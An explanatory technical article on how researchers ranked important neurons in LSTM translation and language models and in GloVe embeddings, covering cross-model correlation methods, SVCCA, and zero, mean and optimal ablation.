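# Finding the most important neurons in LSTM models and GloVe embeddings: position, punctuation and word frequency

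## What is a neuron here, and what makes one important?

A neural network that processes text represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that can be several hundred entries long. Neuron analysis, a branch of interpretability research, studies what each number tracks in the text and how much the network depends on it. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups ranked these numbers by importance in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then a standard design for machine translation and for predicting the next word of a text, and in GloVe, a published table of word vectors.

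The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) reports that the most important neurons in LSTMs include some that track a word's position in the sentence, along with neurons for parentheses, punctuation and conjunctions. The two most important neurons in GloVe track how common a word is. How far these findings amount to a single fact about language models depends on what each study counted as a neuron and what it meant by "important".

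### How an LSTM reads a sentence

A recurrent network takes a sentence one word at a time and passes a summary of what it has read to the next step. In the simplest version the training signal from distant words tends to fade, or blow up, on its way back through the steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM, which they published in 1997, against the fading. It carries two vectors from word to word: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which the rest of the network uses. At word $t$ it receives the word's input vector $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. The standard update, as in *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), is:

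$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \quad \text{(cell state)}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(hidden state)}$$

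The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$, which then stay the same for every word. For each entry of the memory, the forget gate sets how much of the old value is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state.

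A single entry can act as a word counter. Suppose all three of its gates stay at practically 1 and its candidate is always 0.1. The memory then holds 0.1 after the first word, 0.5 after the fifth and 2.0 after the twentieth, while the hidden state is about 0.10, 0.46 and 0.96. Both values grow with each word, though the hidden state flattens out in long sentences. Some entries in trained networks come close to this. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) found memory entries whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so they accumulated whatever came in.

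The forget gate was added to the LSTM later. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared eight variants of the network in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the final tanh were its most critical components. Their reference version also has "peepholes", connections through which the gates read the cell state directly, which the equations above leave out, as many implementations do. That kind of experiment removes a component from the whole network at once, whereas neuron analysis examines single entries.

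A neuron can be an entry in either of the LSTM's two state vectors, $h$ or $c$, which behave differently. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as a "fast" state, recomputed in full at every word, and $c$ as a "slow" one that keeps part of its old value. Karpathy's group studied the slow state, while the two LSTM ranking studies central to this subject used hidden states. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018), a neuron is one entry of $h_t$ in the top layer of a two-layer network, which gives 500 neurons per model. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) defines a neuron in the same general way but counts more of them. It equates 50 neurons with 2.5% of its translation model, which implies a total of 2,000. This matches two layers, two reading directions and 500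 entries each. The "top 50 neurons" are therefore a tenth of the ranked neurons in the first study and a fortieth in the second.

A neuron here is a value that the network recomputes at every word. Neurons are different from weights, which number about two million in a single LSTM layer with 500 inputs and 500 neurons.

### Two LSTM settings, and a table of vectors

In a translation model, one LSTM, the encoder, reads the source sentence and produces a hidden state for each word. A second LSTM, the decoder, writes the translation, drawing on all of those states through a weighting mechanism called attention. Bau and colleagues ranked only the encoder's neurons, so an important neuron in their study holds information the decoder needs about an English sentence the encoder has finished reading.

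A next-word language model instead uses its hidden state after each word to assign a probability to every word that could follow. Dalvi and colleagues trained such models on the source side of their translation data, from United Nations documents and a German–English translation campaign. Their language model reads only left to right, because one that also read backwards would have had access to the word it was supposed to predict. Their translation encoder reads in both directions, and they warn that this could explain some of the differences they found between the two.

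GloVe is a static word embedding, a table with one fixed vector for each word, computed from counts of how often words occur near each other. A program that looks up "bank" gets the same numbers whether the text concerns rivers or loans. The table makes no predictions, so to find out which of its dimensions matter, a researcher has to build something that uses them. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Jiwei Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) took 50-dimensional vectors from GloVe and word2vec, another well-known static embedding, and trained a small network on them for each of several tasks. Some tasks gave the network a word with its neighbours, as in labelling parts of speech or names. Others gave it the word alone, as in predicting its prefix, sentiment or frequency. They then set one dimension at a time to zero and recorded how the trained network's answers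 changed. The resulting scores depend on both the table and the network, and a different task could give a different ranking of the same 50 dimensions.

GloVe gives "the" the same vector whether it is the first word of a sentence or the ninth, so no GloVe dimension can track a word's position.

### Correlation, explained variance, BLEU and perplexity

The Pearson correlation between two series of numbers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

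$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. In the LSTM studies, the two series being compared are usually the values of two neurons, from two separately trained models, over the same test words. If one neuron falls in exact proportion as another rises, their correlation is −1 and they carry the same information, which is why Bau's group ignores the sign. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so dividing every value of a neuron by a thousand leaves its correlations unchanged, even if the neuron then has almost no effect on the rest of the network.

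Explained variance answers a different question: how much of a neuron's variation disappears once some property of the word is held fixed?

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance within groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

For example, a neuron might have the values −0.9, 0 and 0.9 at the three positions of one sentence and −0.7, 0 and 0.7 in another. The six values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.6/6, or about 0.433. The two values at position 1 are each 0.1 from their mean of −0.8, so their variance is 0.01. The variance is also 0.01 at position 3, and it is 0 at position 2. The average variance within positions is about 0.0067, so position explains 1 − 0.0067/0.433, or about 98.5%, of the neuron's variance.

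For the toy neuron, the squared correlation with the position number would also be 98.5%, because the group means happen to lie on a straight line. A neuron with the values 0, 1 and 0 in every sentence would have no correlation with position, yet position would explain all of its variance.

Two neurons from an English–Spanish model in Bau and colleagues show how widely neurons can differ. Position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, and the identity of the current word explains 10%. For neuron 260, position explains 0.71% and word identity explains 94%. The percentages for neuron 464 add up to more than 100% because word identity and position overlap. Certain words tend to open sentences, and full stops close them. A word that occurs only once in the test text forms a group with no variance inside it, so a property with many rare values, such as word identity, can look more explanatory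 than it is.

BLEU and perplexity measure the whole model. BLEU compares a machine translation with a human reference by counting shared sequences of one to four words, with a penalty for output that is too short. The studies report it on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reference is "the committee supported the efforts" and the system produces "the committee supports the efforts", four of five single words match, two of four pairs match, and no three-word sequence matches. One wrong verb form can lower the score a lot, which is partly why researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set.

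Perplexity is for language models. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four equally likely words each time. Damaging a model lowers its BLEU score and raises its perplexity.

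### Three things "important" can mean

A neuron may be important if several models share it. If networks trained separately on different data all develop a neuron that behaves the same way, the task probably requires it. Both LSTM studies use cross-model correlation, which relies on this reasoning. The evidence is indirect, though, because correlation doesn't measure how a network uses a neuron, and separately trained models could also develop similar neurons just because they compute something easy.

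A neuron may also be important because the model performs worse without it. To test this, researchers set the neuron's value to zero and measure the fall in BLEU, the rise in perplexity or the change in the answer. This procedure, called ablation or erasure, gives direct evidence about the model as it stands. Jiwei Li's group used it to score the GloVe dimensions, while the LSTM studies used it to check rankings they had obtained from correlation.

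In a third sense, a neuron is important for a property chosen in advance, such as past tense. The researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from all the neurons, then identifies the neurons with the largest weights. Sajjad and colleagues point out that such methods alone do not show how much a neuron matters to the model's performance, and that a probe may partly memorise its task instead of extracting the property from the network.

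These two kinds of importance are related but not the same. Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from a translation model, following either a part-of-speech probe's ranking or a ranking by cross-model correlation. Following the probe's ranking harmed the model less than following the correlation ranking, but more than removing the neurons at the bottom of the correlation ranking.

All three also depend on how a network stores information. Information is localized when one or a few neurons carry it and distributed when many carry it jointly. In Dalvi's translation models, a couple of neurons sufficed for the names of months, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen each. Ranking neurons one at a time favours localized information. Suppose one model keeps two unrelated quantities of equal variance in two separate neurons, and another keeps their sum in one neuron and their difference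 in another. Both models hold the same information, yet no neuron in the first correlates with any neuron in the second above about 0.71. A property that every model stores in a single neuron does not have its correlation reduced in this way. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is stored like this, while word identity is often distributed.

### Where the finding comes from

The survey's paragraph draws on research that differed in the system, the unit and the sense of "important":

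| Study | What it ranked | Main measure | Found near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | hidden-state neurons in translation encoders | agreement between models | position, specific words, parentheses |
| Dalvi and colleagues | hidden-state neurons in translation encoders and language models | agreement between models | position, conjunctions, determiners, punctuation |
| Jiwei Li and colleagues | GloVe dimensions, through networks trained on them | change in the answer after erasure | two frequency dimensions |

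The findings about position and punctuation come from LSTMs, and the finding about frequency comes from GloVe. No single ranking included all three, and GloVe neurons could not have encoded position. An LSTM neuron could well track word frequency, though. Because a word's identity determines its frequency, identity would explain much of that neuron's variance. Identity explains 94% of the variance in neuron 260, so it might track frequency, but it might instead respond to something else about the word.

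The LSTM evidence is also less independent than two papers would suggest, because the same six people wrote both, and three of them later wrote the survey. Both papers cite some outside support from Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret, who reported in 2016 that translation networks track length.

The survey's wording is in places stronger than its sources. It describes the unsupervised ranking as "dominated" by position and closed-class words, but Dalvi's group reports only "several" position neurons among the top ones. It says the two frequency dimensions matter in all of GloVe's predictions, but Jiwei Li and colleagues found that one dimension dominated almost all tasks and that the other took over only after they removed the first and retrained. It also credits Karpathy and colleagues with a neuron for word position, but they describe a memory entry whose value starts high and decays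 with each character until the next line break.

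## How can agreement between separately trained models rank neurons?

Swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its output. So when two translation models start from different random weights, neuron 464 in one has no particular connection to neuron 464 in the other. To compare the models, a researcher has to search the second for a neuron whose activation rises and falls on the same words.

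Bau and colleagues used the success of that search to measure a neuron's importance. They hypothesized that different translation models learn similar properties, so whatever matters to the task should reappear in every model trained on it, though in a differently numbered neuron. The ranking relies on the converse, that a property which reappears across models is important. That assumption needs separate evidence, which comes from the removal experiments.

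### The idea came from vision networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Yixuan Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that perform equally well also work similarly inside. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four had the same design, adapted from the 2012 network AlexNet, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

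The researchers recorded the output of every unit over ImageNet's validation images. In the layers they compared, a unit was a whole channel, meaning one filter applied at every place in the image. They then correlated each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of another, and paired the units in two ways. The looser method, which they call semi-matching, pairs each unit with the one it correlates with most, even if several units share the same partner. The stricter method uses each partner only once.

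Some units had almost perfect counterparts, while others had nothing similar in the second network. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, made little difference, as seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

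If a unit has no single counterpart in the other network, several units there might together carry its information. To test this, Yixuan Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly accurate prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the three later layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They concluded that the first two layers mix a local code with a "slightly distributed" one, in which a few units share a feature.

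They wrote that different networks might relearn a well-matched unit because it is important, because it is independent enough of the other units, or because it is privileged in some other way. They left it to future work to test the effect of removing a network's poorly matched filters. The LSTM studies adopted the first explanation, importance, and ran a version of that experiment on translation models.

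*Exploring Cross-model Neuronal Correlations in the Context of Predicting Model Performance* (Ehsani Oskouie, 2024; last revised November 2025) later used cross-model correlation to judge whole models rather than to rank the neurons inside one.

### The models in the two LSTM studies

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on the United Nations parallel corpus, a collection of UN documents in several languages. Fifteen translate from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language. The other three are auto-encoders, which reproduce the English sentence they are given. They trained the three models for each target language on different parts of the corpus, each with 500,000 sentences.

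In every model, a small network reads each word's letters to produce its input vector, so the encoder has information about spelling, such as an "-ed" ending, from the start. All 18 encoders read English, so their neurons can be compared on the same test sentences, where each neuron has a value for each word. The comparison uses the 500 neurons in each encoder's top layer, so a neuron has 17 × 500, or 8,500, possible partners in the other 17 models.

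Dalvi and colleagues worked with smaller groups of three models. They used two million UN sentences for translation between English and French in both directions. They split the data for each language pair, including German–English, into three equal parts and trained one translation model on each, with identical settings but different starting weights. They trained the language models the same way. They could therefore compare each neuron with those in only two other models, both trained on the same task in the same language or language pair.

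A neuron that reappears in all three of Dalvi's English–French models may hold something that only French requires, but one that reappears in all 18 of Bau's models has to hold something useful for translating into Arabic, Chinese and French, and for copying English.

### MaxCorr and MinCorr

Let $x_i^m$ stand for the values of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the test words, and let ρ be the Pearson correlation. The first ranking of Bau and colleagues uses the neuron's best match anywhere:

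$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

A neuron's score is its largest absolute correlation with any neuron in any other model. Each model's neurons are then ranked separately by this score. With two models, this is Yixuan Li's semi-matching, except that it ignores the sign of the correlation. As in semi-matching, several neurons can score highly because they correlate with the same partner, so the top of the ranking can contain several near-copies of one neuron.

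The second ranking finds the best match in each other model separately and keeps the worst of them:

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\; \max_{j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

Suppose there are three models, and two neurons in model 1 have these best matches:

| Neuron | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
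| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

MaxCorr ranks A first because A correlates very strongly with a neuron in one other model, while MinCorr ranks B first because B correlates well with some neuron in every other model. Adding a fourth model can never lower a neuron's MaxCorr or raise its MinCorr. MinCorr is therefore sensitive to the least similar model in the collection.

A neuron that responds to verb tense in an English–Arabic model shows the effect in real data. Bau and colleagues list its best match in each of the 17 other models. The strongest correlation is −0.69, in a French model, so the neuron's MaxCorr is 0.69. The weakest is −0.03, in one of the auto-encoders, which is very low for the best of 500 candidates. If the minimum runs over all 17 other models, as the formula implies, the neuron's MinCorr is 0.03. Without the three auto-encoders it would be 0.18, from a Chinese model.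 The researchers explain that a model that only copies English does not need to work out tense, and that Chinese verbs do not mark it. A neuron can therefore be useful for most of the translation tasks and still rank near the bottom by MinCorr.

Dropping the sign matters for the tense neuron because twelve of its 17 best matches are negative. The sign of an LSTM neuron is arbitrary, because negating the weights and offset that produce its candidate value negates the neuron's value at every word, and negating the weights applied to that value cancels the change. The units in Yixuan Li's vision networks cannot be negated this way because they replace negative values with zero.

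Dalvi and colleagues print the MaxCorr score without the absolute value, so the formula as written ignores negatively correlated counterparts. If signs are random, a neuron with a true counterpart in both other models has a one-in-four chance that both are negatively correlated with it, and its score would then come from a weaker, unrelated match. The omission may be only a misprint, since the same people wrote the other paper. But if the code followed the printed formula, that study ranks some widely shared neurons too low.

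### LinReg and the question of scale

MaxCorr and MinCorr both need a single neuron in one model to resemble a single neuron in another. The third ranking drops half of that requirement. Bau and colleagues predict the neuron from all 500 neurons of another model $m'$ by linear regression, which chooses the weights $w_j$ and offset $b$ that make the mean squared error over the $T$ test words as small as possible:

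$$\text{LinReg}(x_i^m) = \min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(x_i^m(t) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{500} w_j\, x_j^{m'}(t)\Big)^2$$

The neuron with the lowest error comes first. The paper does not say how the errors from several other models combine into one score.

Regression can find information that correlation between single neurons misses. In the earlier example, one model holds two quantities separately and the other holds their sum and difference. No single neurons correlate closely across the two models, but half the sum plus half the difference gives the first quantity exactly, so the regression error is zero. Unlike Yixuan Li's version, this regression has no stated penalty on the number of weights, so a low error shows that the other model holds the information but not how many neurons are needed to recover it.

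Squared error, unlike correlation, depends on a neuron's scale. It equals

$$\text{error} = \text{variance of the neuron} \times (1 - R^2)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the neuron's variance that the regression accounts for. Consider a neuron with a variance of 0.25 and an $R^2$ of 0.95. Its error is 0.0125. A second neuron barely moves, with a variance of 0.01, and the regression accounts for only 10% of that. Its error is 0.009, so it ranks above the first neuron even though the other model hardly predicts it at all. Rescaling every neuron to a variance of 1 beforehand removes the problem. The errors become 0.05 and 0.90, and the order reverses.

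The published paper does not mention such a step. Yixuan Li and colleagues did rescale their units, because they fitted all the predictions of a layer together and units with large values would otherwise have dominated the fit. When each neuron has its own regression, differences in scale don't harm the fit, but they can distort the comparison of errors between neurons.

### SVCCA ranks directions

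The fourth ranking replaces single neurons with weighted sums of neurons in both models. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis, a quick two-step method for comparing whole layers. It treats a neuron as the list of its values over a dataset, and a layer as the space of all weighted sums of its neurons. A direction in that space is one such sum, for example 0.6 times neuron 12 minus 0.8 times neuron 340.

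The first step discards directions along which the layer hardly varies, which Raghu's group regards as mostly noise. Bau and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to it, and so on. They keep as many directions as they need to cover 99% of the total variance. If the variances were 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, the first two directions would cover 90% and the first three 99.5%, so they would keep three.

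The second step, canonical correlation analysis, takes the components $p_k$ that remain in each of two models and looks for the pair of weighted sums that correlate most strongly:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \rho\Big(\sum_k a_k\, p_k^{m},\; \sum_k b_k\, p_k^{m'}\Big)$$

It then looks for the next pair, requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until one model has no components left. The results are pairs of directions and their correlations $\rho_1 \geq \rho_2 \geq \dots$, which Bau's group used to rank the directions. The second step doesn't use variance, so a direction that survived the 99% cut can rank first even if the layer varies very little along it.

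Raghu and colleagues tested the method on pairs of image networks that differed in their starting weights. When they kept only the part of a 512-neuron layer's output that lay along the top 25 directions, accuracy stayed almost as high as with the full layer, without any retraining. Keeping the 100 neurons most closely tied to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves, which suggested to them that each direction involves five or more neurons on average. At least in those networks, a list of top neurons would therefore have been a poor guide to what the two models had in common.

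However, a direction is harder to interpret than a neuron, and sometimes the choice of direction is arbitrary. In the example of the sum and the difference, SVCCA finds two perfect correlations. Because the correlations are equal, the original quantities, their sum and difference, and any other rotation of the two serve equally well, so SVCCA does not single out the first model's neurons.

### From localized to distributed

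The rankings differ in how a piece of information must be stored to score well:

| Ranking | In the model being ranked | In the other models |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | in one neuron | in one neuron, in at least one model |
| MinCorr | in one neuron | in one neuron, in every model |
| LinReg | in one neuron | in any weighted sum of neurons |
| SVCCA | in any weighted sum of neurons | in any weighted sum of neurons |

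MinCorr requires localized storage most strictly, and SVCCA allows the most distributed storage. This ordering matches the results near the top of each list, where MinCorr favoured position most, while LinReg and especially SVCCA favoured the identity of the current word.

For one English–Spanish model, Bau and colleagues list the top 20 neurons by each of the three rankings. Seven neurons appear on all three lists. MaxCorr's list shares only those seven with MinCorr's and eight with LinReg's, while MinCorr's and LinReg's share twelve. Two random lists of 20 from 500 neurons would share fewer than one on average, so the rankings agree far more than chance would predict, but more than half of MaxCorr's list is missing from each of the others. One of its distinctive entries, in 14th place, separates English nouns by the gender of their Spanish translations. That distinction doesn't help a model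 translate into Chinese, which may be why the neuron is absent from MinCorr's top 20. Another neuron, which follows the boundaries of noun phrases, ranks 9th by MaxCorr, 53rd by MinCorr and 58th by LinReg.

The overlap also suggests that LinReg did not mostly pick out low-variance neurons, since MinCorr does not depend on a neuron's variance and its list includes twelve of LinReg's top 20. Either the researchers rescaled the neurons, or the differences in variance were too small to dominate the ranking in this model. Low variance could still have helped the other eight neurons rank in LinReg's top 20.

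A ranking also puts some neurons at the top even when the models agree only weakly. The paper's tables give ranks but, except for the tense neuron, not the correlations behind them. So a reader cannot tell whether the 50th neuron by MaxCorr has a correlation of 0.9 or 0.5 with its closest match in another model. Yixuan Li's figures for each layer do show such differences. Neither LSTM study compared its correlations with those for randomly rotated hidden states, a baseline that later work on Transformers used.

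### Could one model be enough?

Cross-model ranking requires at least one extra model that may serve no other purpose, so Dalvi and colleagues tried ranking the neurons of a single model by simple statistics. They used variance, on the idea that a neuron whose activation varies more may matter more, and "distance from the mean", which they don't define further. The top 50 neurons in each of these rankings included fewer than five (under 10%) of the top 50 in the cross-model ranking. Two random lists of 50 from the model's roughly 2,000 neurons would share about one. Removing neurons in order of either statistic, from high to low or from low to high, also damaged translation less than removing them in cross-model order.

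The low overlap means that the cross-model ranking mostly selects different neurons from those whose activations vary most. It does not by itself show which ranking is better, so the removal experiments are needed to judge that.

Bau and colleagues had more success with a different shortcut. Researchers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The group used MaxCorr to rank the neurons in the final checkpoint of an English–Spanish model by comparing it with earlier checkpoints from the same run. This ranking shared eight of its top 10 neurons and 34 of its top 50 with the ranking from separately trained models. For an English–Arabic model, the overlaps were seven and 33. Chance alone would give an overlap of about five in the top 50.

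This means that producing a usable ranking takes much less computation, but it also complicates the reasoning behind the method. Checkpoints share their starting weights and training data, and a neuron that has stopped changing will match its earlier version whether or not the task requires that neuron. Perhaps the neurons that every translation model needs also settle early in training. Or perhaps both comparisons give high ranks to neurons whose behaviour is simple and steady, and counting position is as simple and steady as anything an encoder computes.

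## How does removing a neuron test whether the model needs it?

A ranking by cross-model correlation predicts which neurons matter. To test the prediction, researchers switch neurons off and measure how much worse the model gets. Jiwei Li's group switched off one word-vector dimension at a time and scored each one. In the two LSTM studies, researchers switched off more and more neurons together, in the order of an existing ranking.

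### One dimension at a time

Jiwei Li and colleagues start from the network's loss on a training example $e$ with the correct label $c$. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, $S(e,c) = -\log P(c)$. They set dimension $d$ to zero, run the trained network again, and get a second loss, $S(e,c,\neg d)$. The importance of the dimension is the average relative change over the set $E$ of such examples:

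$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

Suppose zeroing a dimension lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss then rises from 0.105 to 0.693, a relative rise of 0.588/0.105, or about 5.6.

The published formula has the two losses in the numerator the other way round, which would make this harmful removal score −5.6. That must be a misprint. The researchers use the same formula to score words in a sentiment task, where they read a negative score as a sign that erasing the word helps, and where the top word, "masterpiece", scores 104. As printed, the formula can never give more than 1, because a loss cannot fall below zero. With the terms reversed it can never give less than −1, and the lowest score they list is −0.93. (They also call $S$ a log-likelihood, although it carries a minus sign, but the sign of $S$ cancels in the ratio.)

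Dividing by the original loss has a larger effect on the results than the misprint does. It gives the most weight to the examples on which the network was almost certain:

| Probability of the right answer | Loss | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.010 to 0.105 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.105 to 0.693 | 0.588 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.10 | 0.693 to 2.303 | 1.609 | 2.3 |

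The first removal hardly matters in practice, since the network still gives the right answer a probability of 90%, yet it scores four times as high as the third. One extreme example can also dominate the average. If the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9 on one example in a thousand and nothing else changes, the dimension scores about 1.05, slightly more than if removing it had doubled the loss on every example. Dividing the total rise in loss by the total original loss would avoid this.

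Within one task, every dimension is scored on the same examples and the same original losses, so the ranking is at least consistent. Comparisons between networks are less reliable. "Masterpiece" scores 104 in an LSTM that reads in both directions, 32 in one that reads left to right, and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. Jiwei Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates help it focus on sentiment words. But the score divides by the original loss, so a network that started with a lower loss would get a higher score from the same absolute rise, which may explain part of the difference. The word-frequency task needs a different loss, presumably squared error, because its network predicts a number rather than label probabilities.

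### Down a ranking, from both ends

In the cumulative test, Bau and colleagues run the encoder on the whole sentence, set the chosen neurons to zero in the hidden state of every source word, and then run the decoder. Because the encoder has already finished, the zeroing cannot affect its computation. For a neuron that counts words, the test therefore measures how much the decoder relies on the count.

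They zeroed more and more neurons, starting once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. If the ranking had nothing to do with importance, the two curves would fall at about the same rate. Dalvi and colleagues ran the same comparison on their own models, with these results:

| Study | Ranking | Removed | BLEU lost, from the top | BLEU lost, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg | 50 of 500 neurons | 15–20 | 2–3 |
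| Bau and colleagues | SVCCA | 5 directions | 15 | less; no figure in the text |
| Dalvi and colleagues | best match in another model | 50 of about 2,000 neurons | 15–20 | 0.5 |

The figures in the first two rows come from one English–Spanish model. Bau's group saw the same pattern in their other language pairs, and Dalvi's group saw it in all of theirs. In Dalvi's language models, removing the top neurons also raised perplexity much more than removing the bottom ones, though the paper shows this only in a chart.

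In both studies, removing 50 neurons lowered the models' scores by 15 to 20 points, although Dalvi's models had about four times as many neurons. The experiments may also differ in when the neurons were zeroed, which Dalvi and colleagues do not say. Their count of 2,000 neurons implies that they included the encoder's lower layer. If so, they would have had to zero those neurons while the encoder was still running, because attention normally reads only the top layer. Some of the damage would then pass through the rest of the encoder.

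Removing a direction takes more work than removing a neuron, because no single entry of the hidden state can be set to zero. Bau and colleagues instead project every hidden state onto the space spanned by the directions they keep:

$$E' = E\,C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

The rows of $E$ are the hidden states and the columns of $C$ are the remaining directions. Suppose a model has two neurons and the only remaining direction is their sum. A hidden state of (3, 1) then becomes (2, 2), which keeps the sum, removes the difference, and changes both neurons. Similarly, removing five directions can slightly change all 500 neurons. That makes five directions and 50 neurons hard to compare as amounts, but it does suggest that the decoder depends most on a few combinations of neurons.

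A ranking could produce the gap between top and bottom just by placing inactive neurons last. A neuron that stays close to zero on every word will probably not correlate well with anything, and setting it to zero changes little. Dalvi's comparison with a ranking by variance, in a German–English model, is evidence against this being the full explanation. If the damage depended only on how much a neuron's activation varies, removing the highest-variance neurons first should have hurt translation at least as much as following the cross-model ranking, but it hurt less.

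Cumulative removal also doesn't show how much damage comes from each neuron. The top 50 include neurons for position, specific words and parentheses, and the loss of 15 to 20 points comes from removing them all together. The experiment supports the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the position neurons.

### What does zero mean to the model?

Setting a neuron to zero removes the information it carried, but the rest of the network still processes the zero as if it carried information. The position neuron that Dalvi and colleagues display is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end, so zeroing it gives every word the value normally found in the middle. The hidden value of the word counter described earlier ran from 0.10 at the first word to 0.96 at the twentieth, so zero is below any value that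 neuron produces.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or produce a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. The drop in performance includes both effects, but only deletion reflects what the neuron contributed.

An example from Bau's group shows how much the result depends on the value a neuron is set to. One neuron in an English–Spanish model responds to whether a noun is singular or plural. They set it to various values on the word "parties" in "The interested parties". At zero, the Spanish translation stays "Las partes interesadas". At 0.125 it becomes singular, and at −1 it becomes the nonsensical "abiertas particulares". Ablating the neuron to zero would therefore make it seem to do nothing on this phrase.

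Researchers now use at least four kinds of replacement. To compare them, take a neuron that has the value 0.4 on half the words and 0.8 on the other half, and suppose that the damage grows with the squared change in its value:

| Replacement | Value used | Average squared change | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.40 | variance plus squared mean |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.04 | variance |
| Resampled | the neuron's value on a random other word | 0.08 | twice the variance |
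| Optimized | the constant that does the least damage | 0.04 | variance (here the same as the mean) |

Zeroing does ten times as much damage as using the mean only because the neuron's average is far from zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction for attention heads, which move information between words in a Transformer, the design that has replaced the LSTM in most language systems. Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper deliberately uses zero ablation as an aggressive test of switching off a group of heads completely. The two methods give nearly the same result for a neuron that averages about zero, such as a position neuron with equal negative and positive swings.

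Damage in a real network does not follow a squared-distance rule, so the best constant need not be the mean. Li and Janson define it as the value $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output for input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output when the component is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from many constants. Since the best constant carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a resampled value to spoofing.

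They measured the difference in GPT-2-small, an early Transformer language model, on a task that requires it to name the right person. If a text says that Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Zeroing a typical component therefore did about nine times as much damage as was unavoidable.

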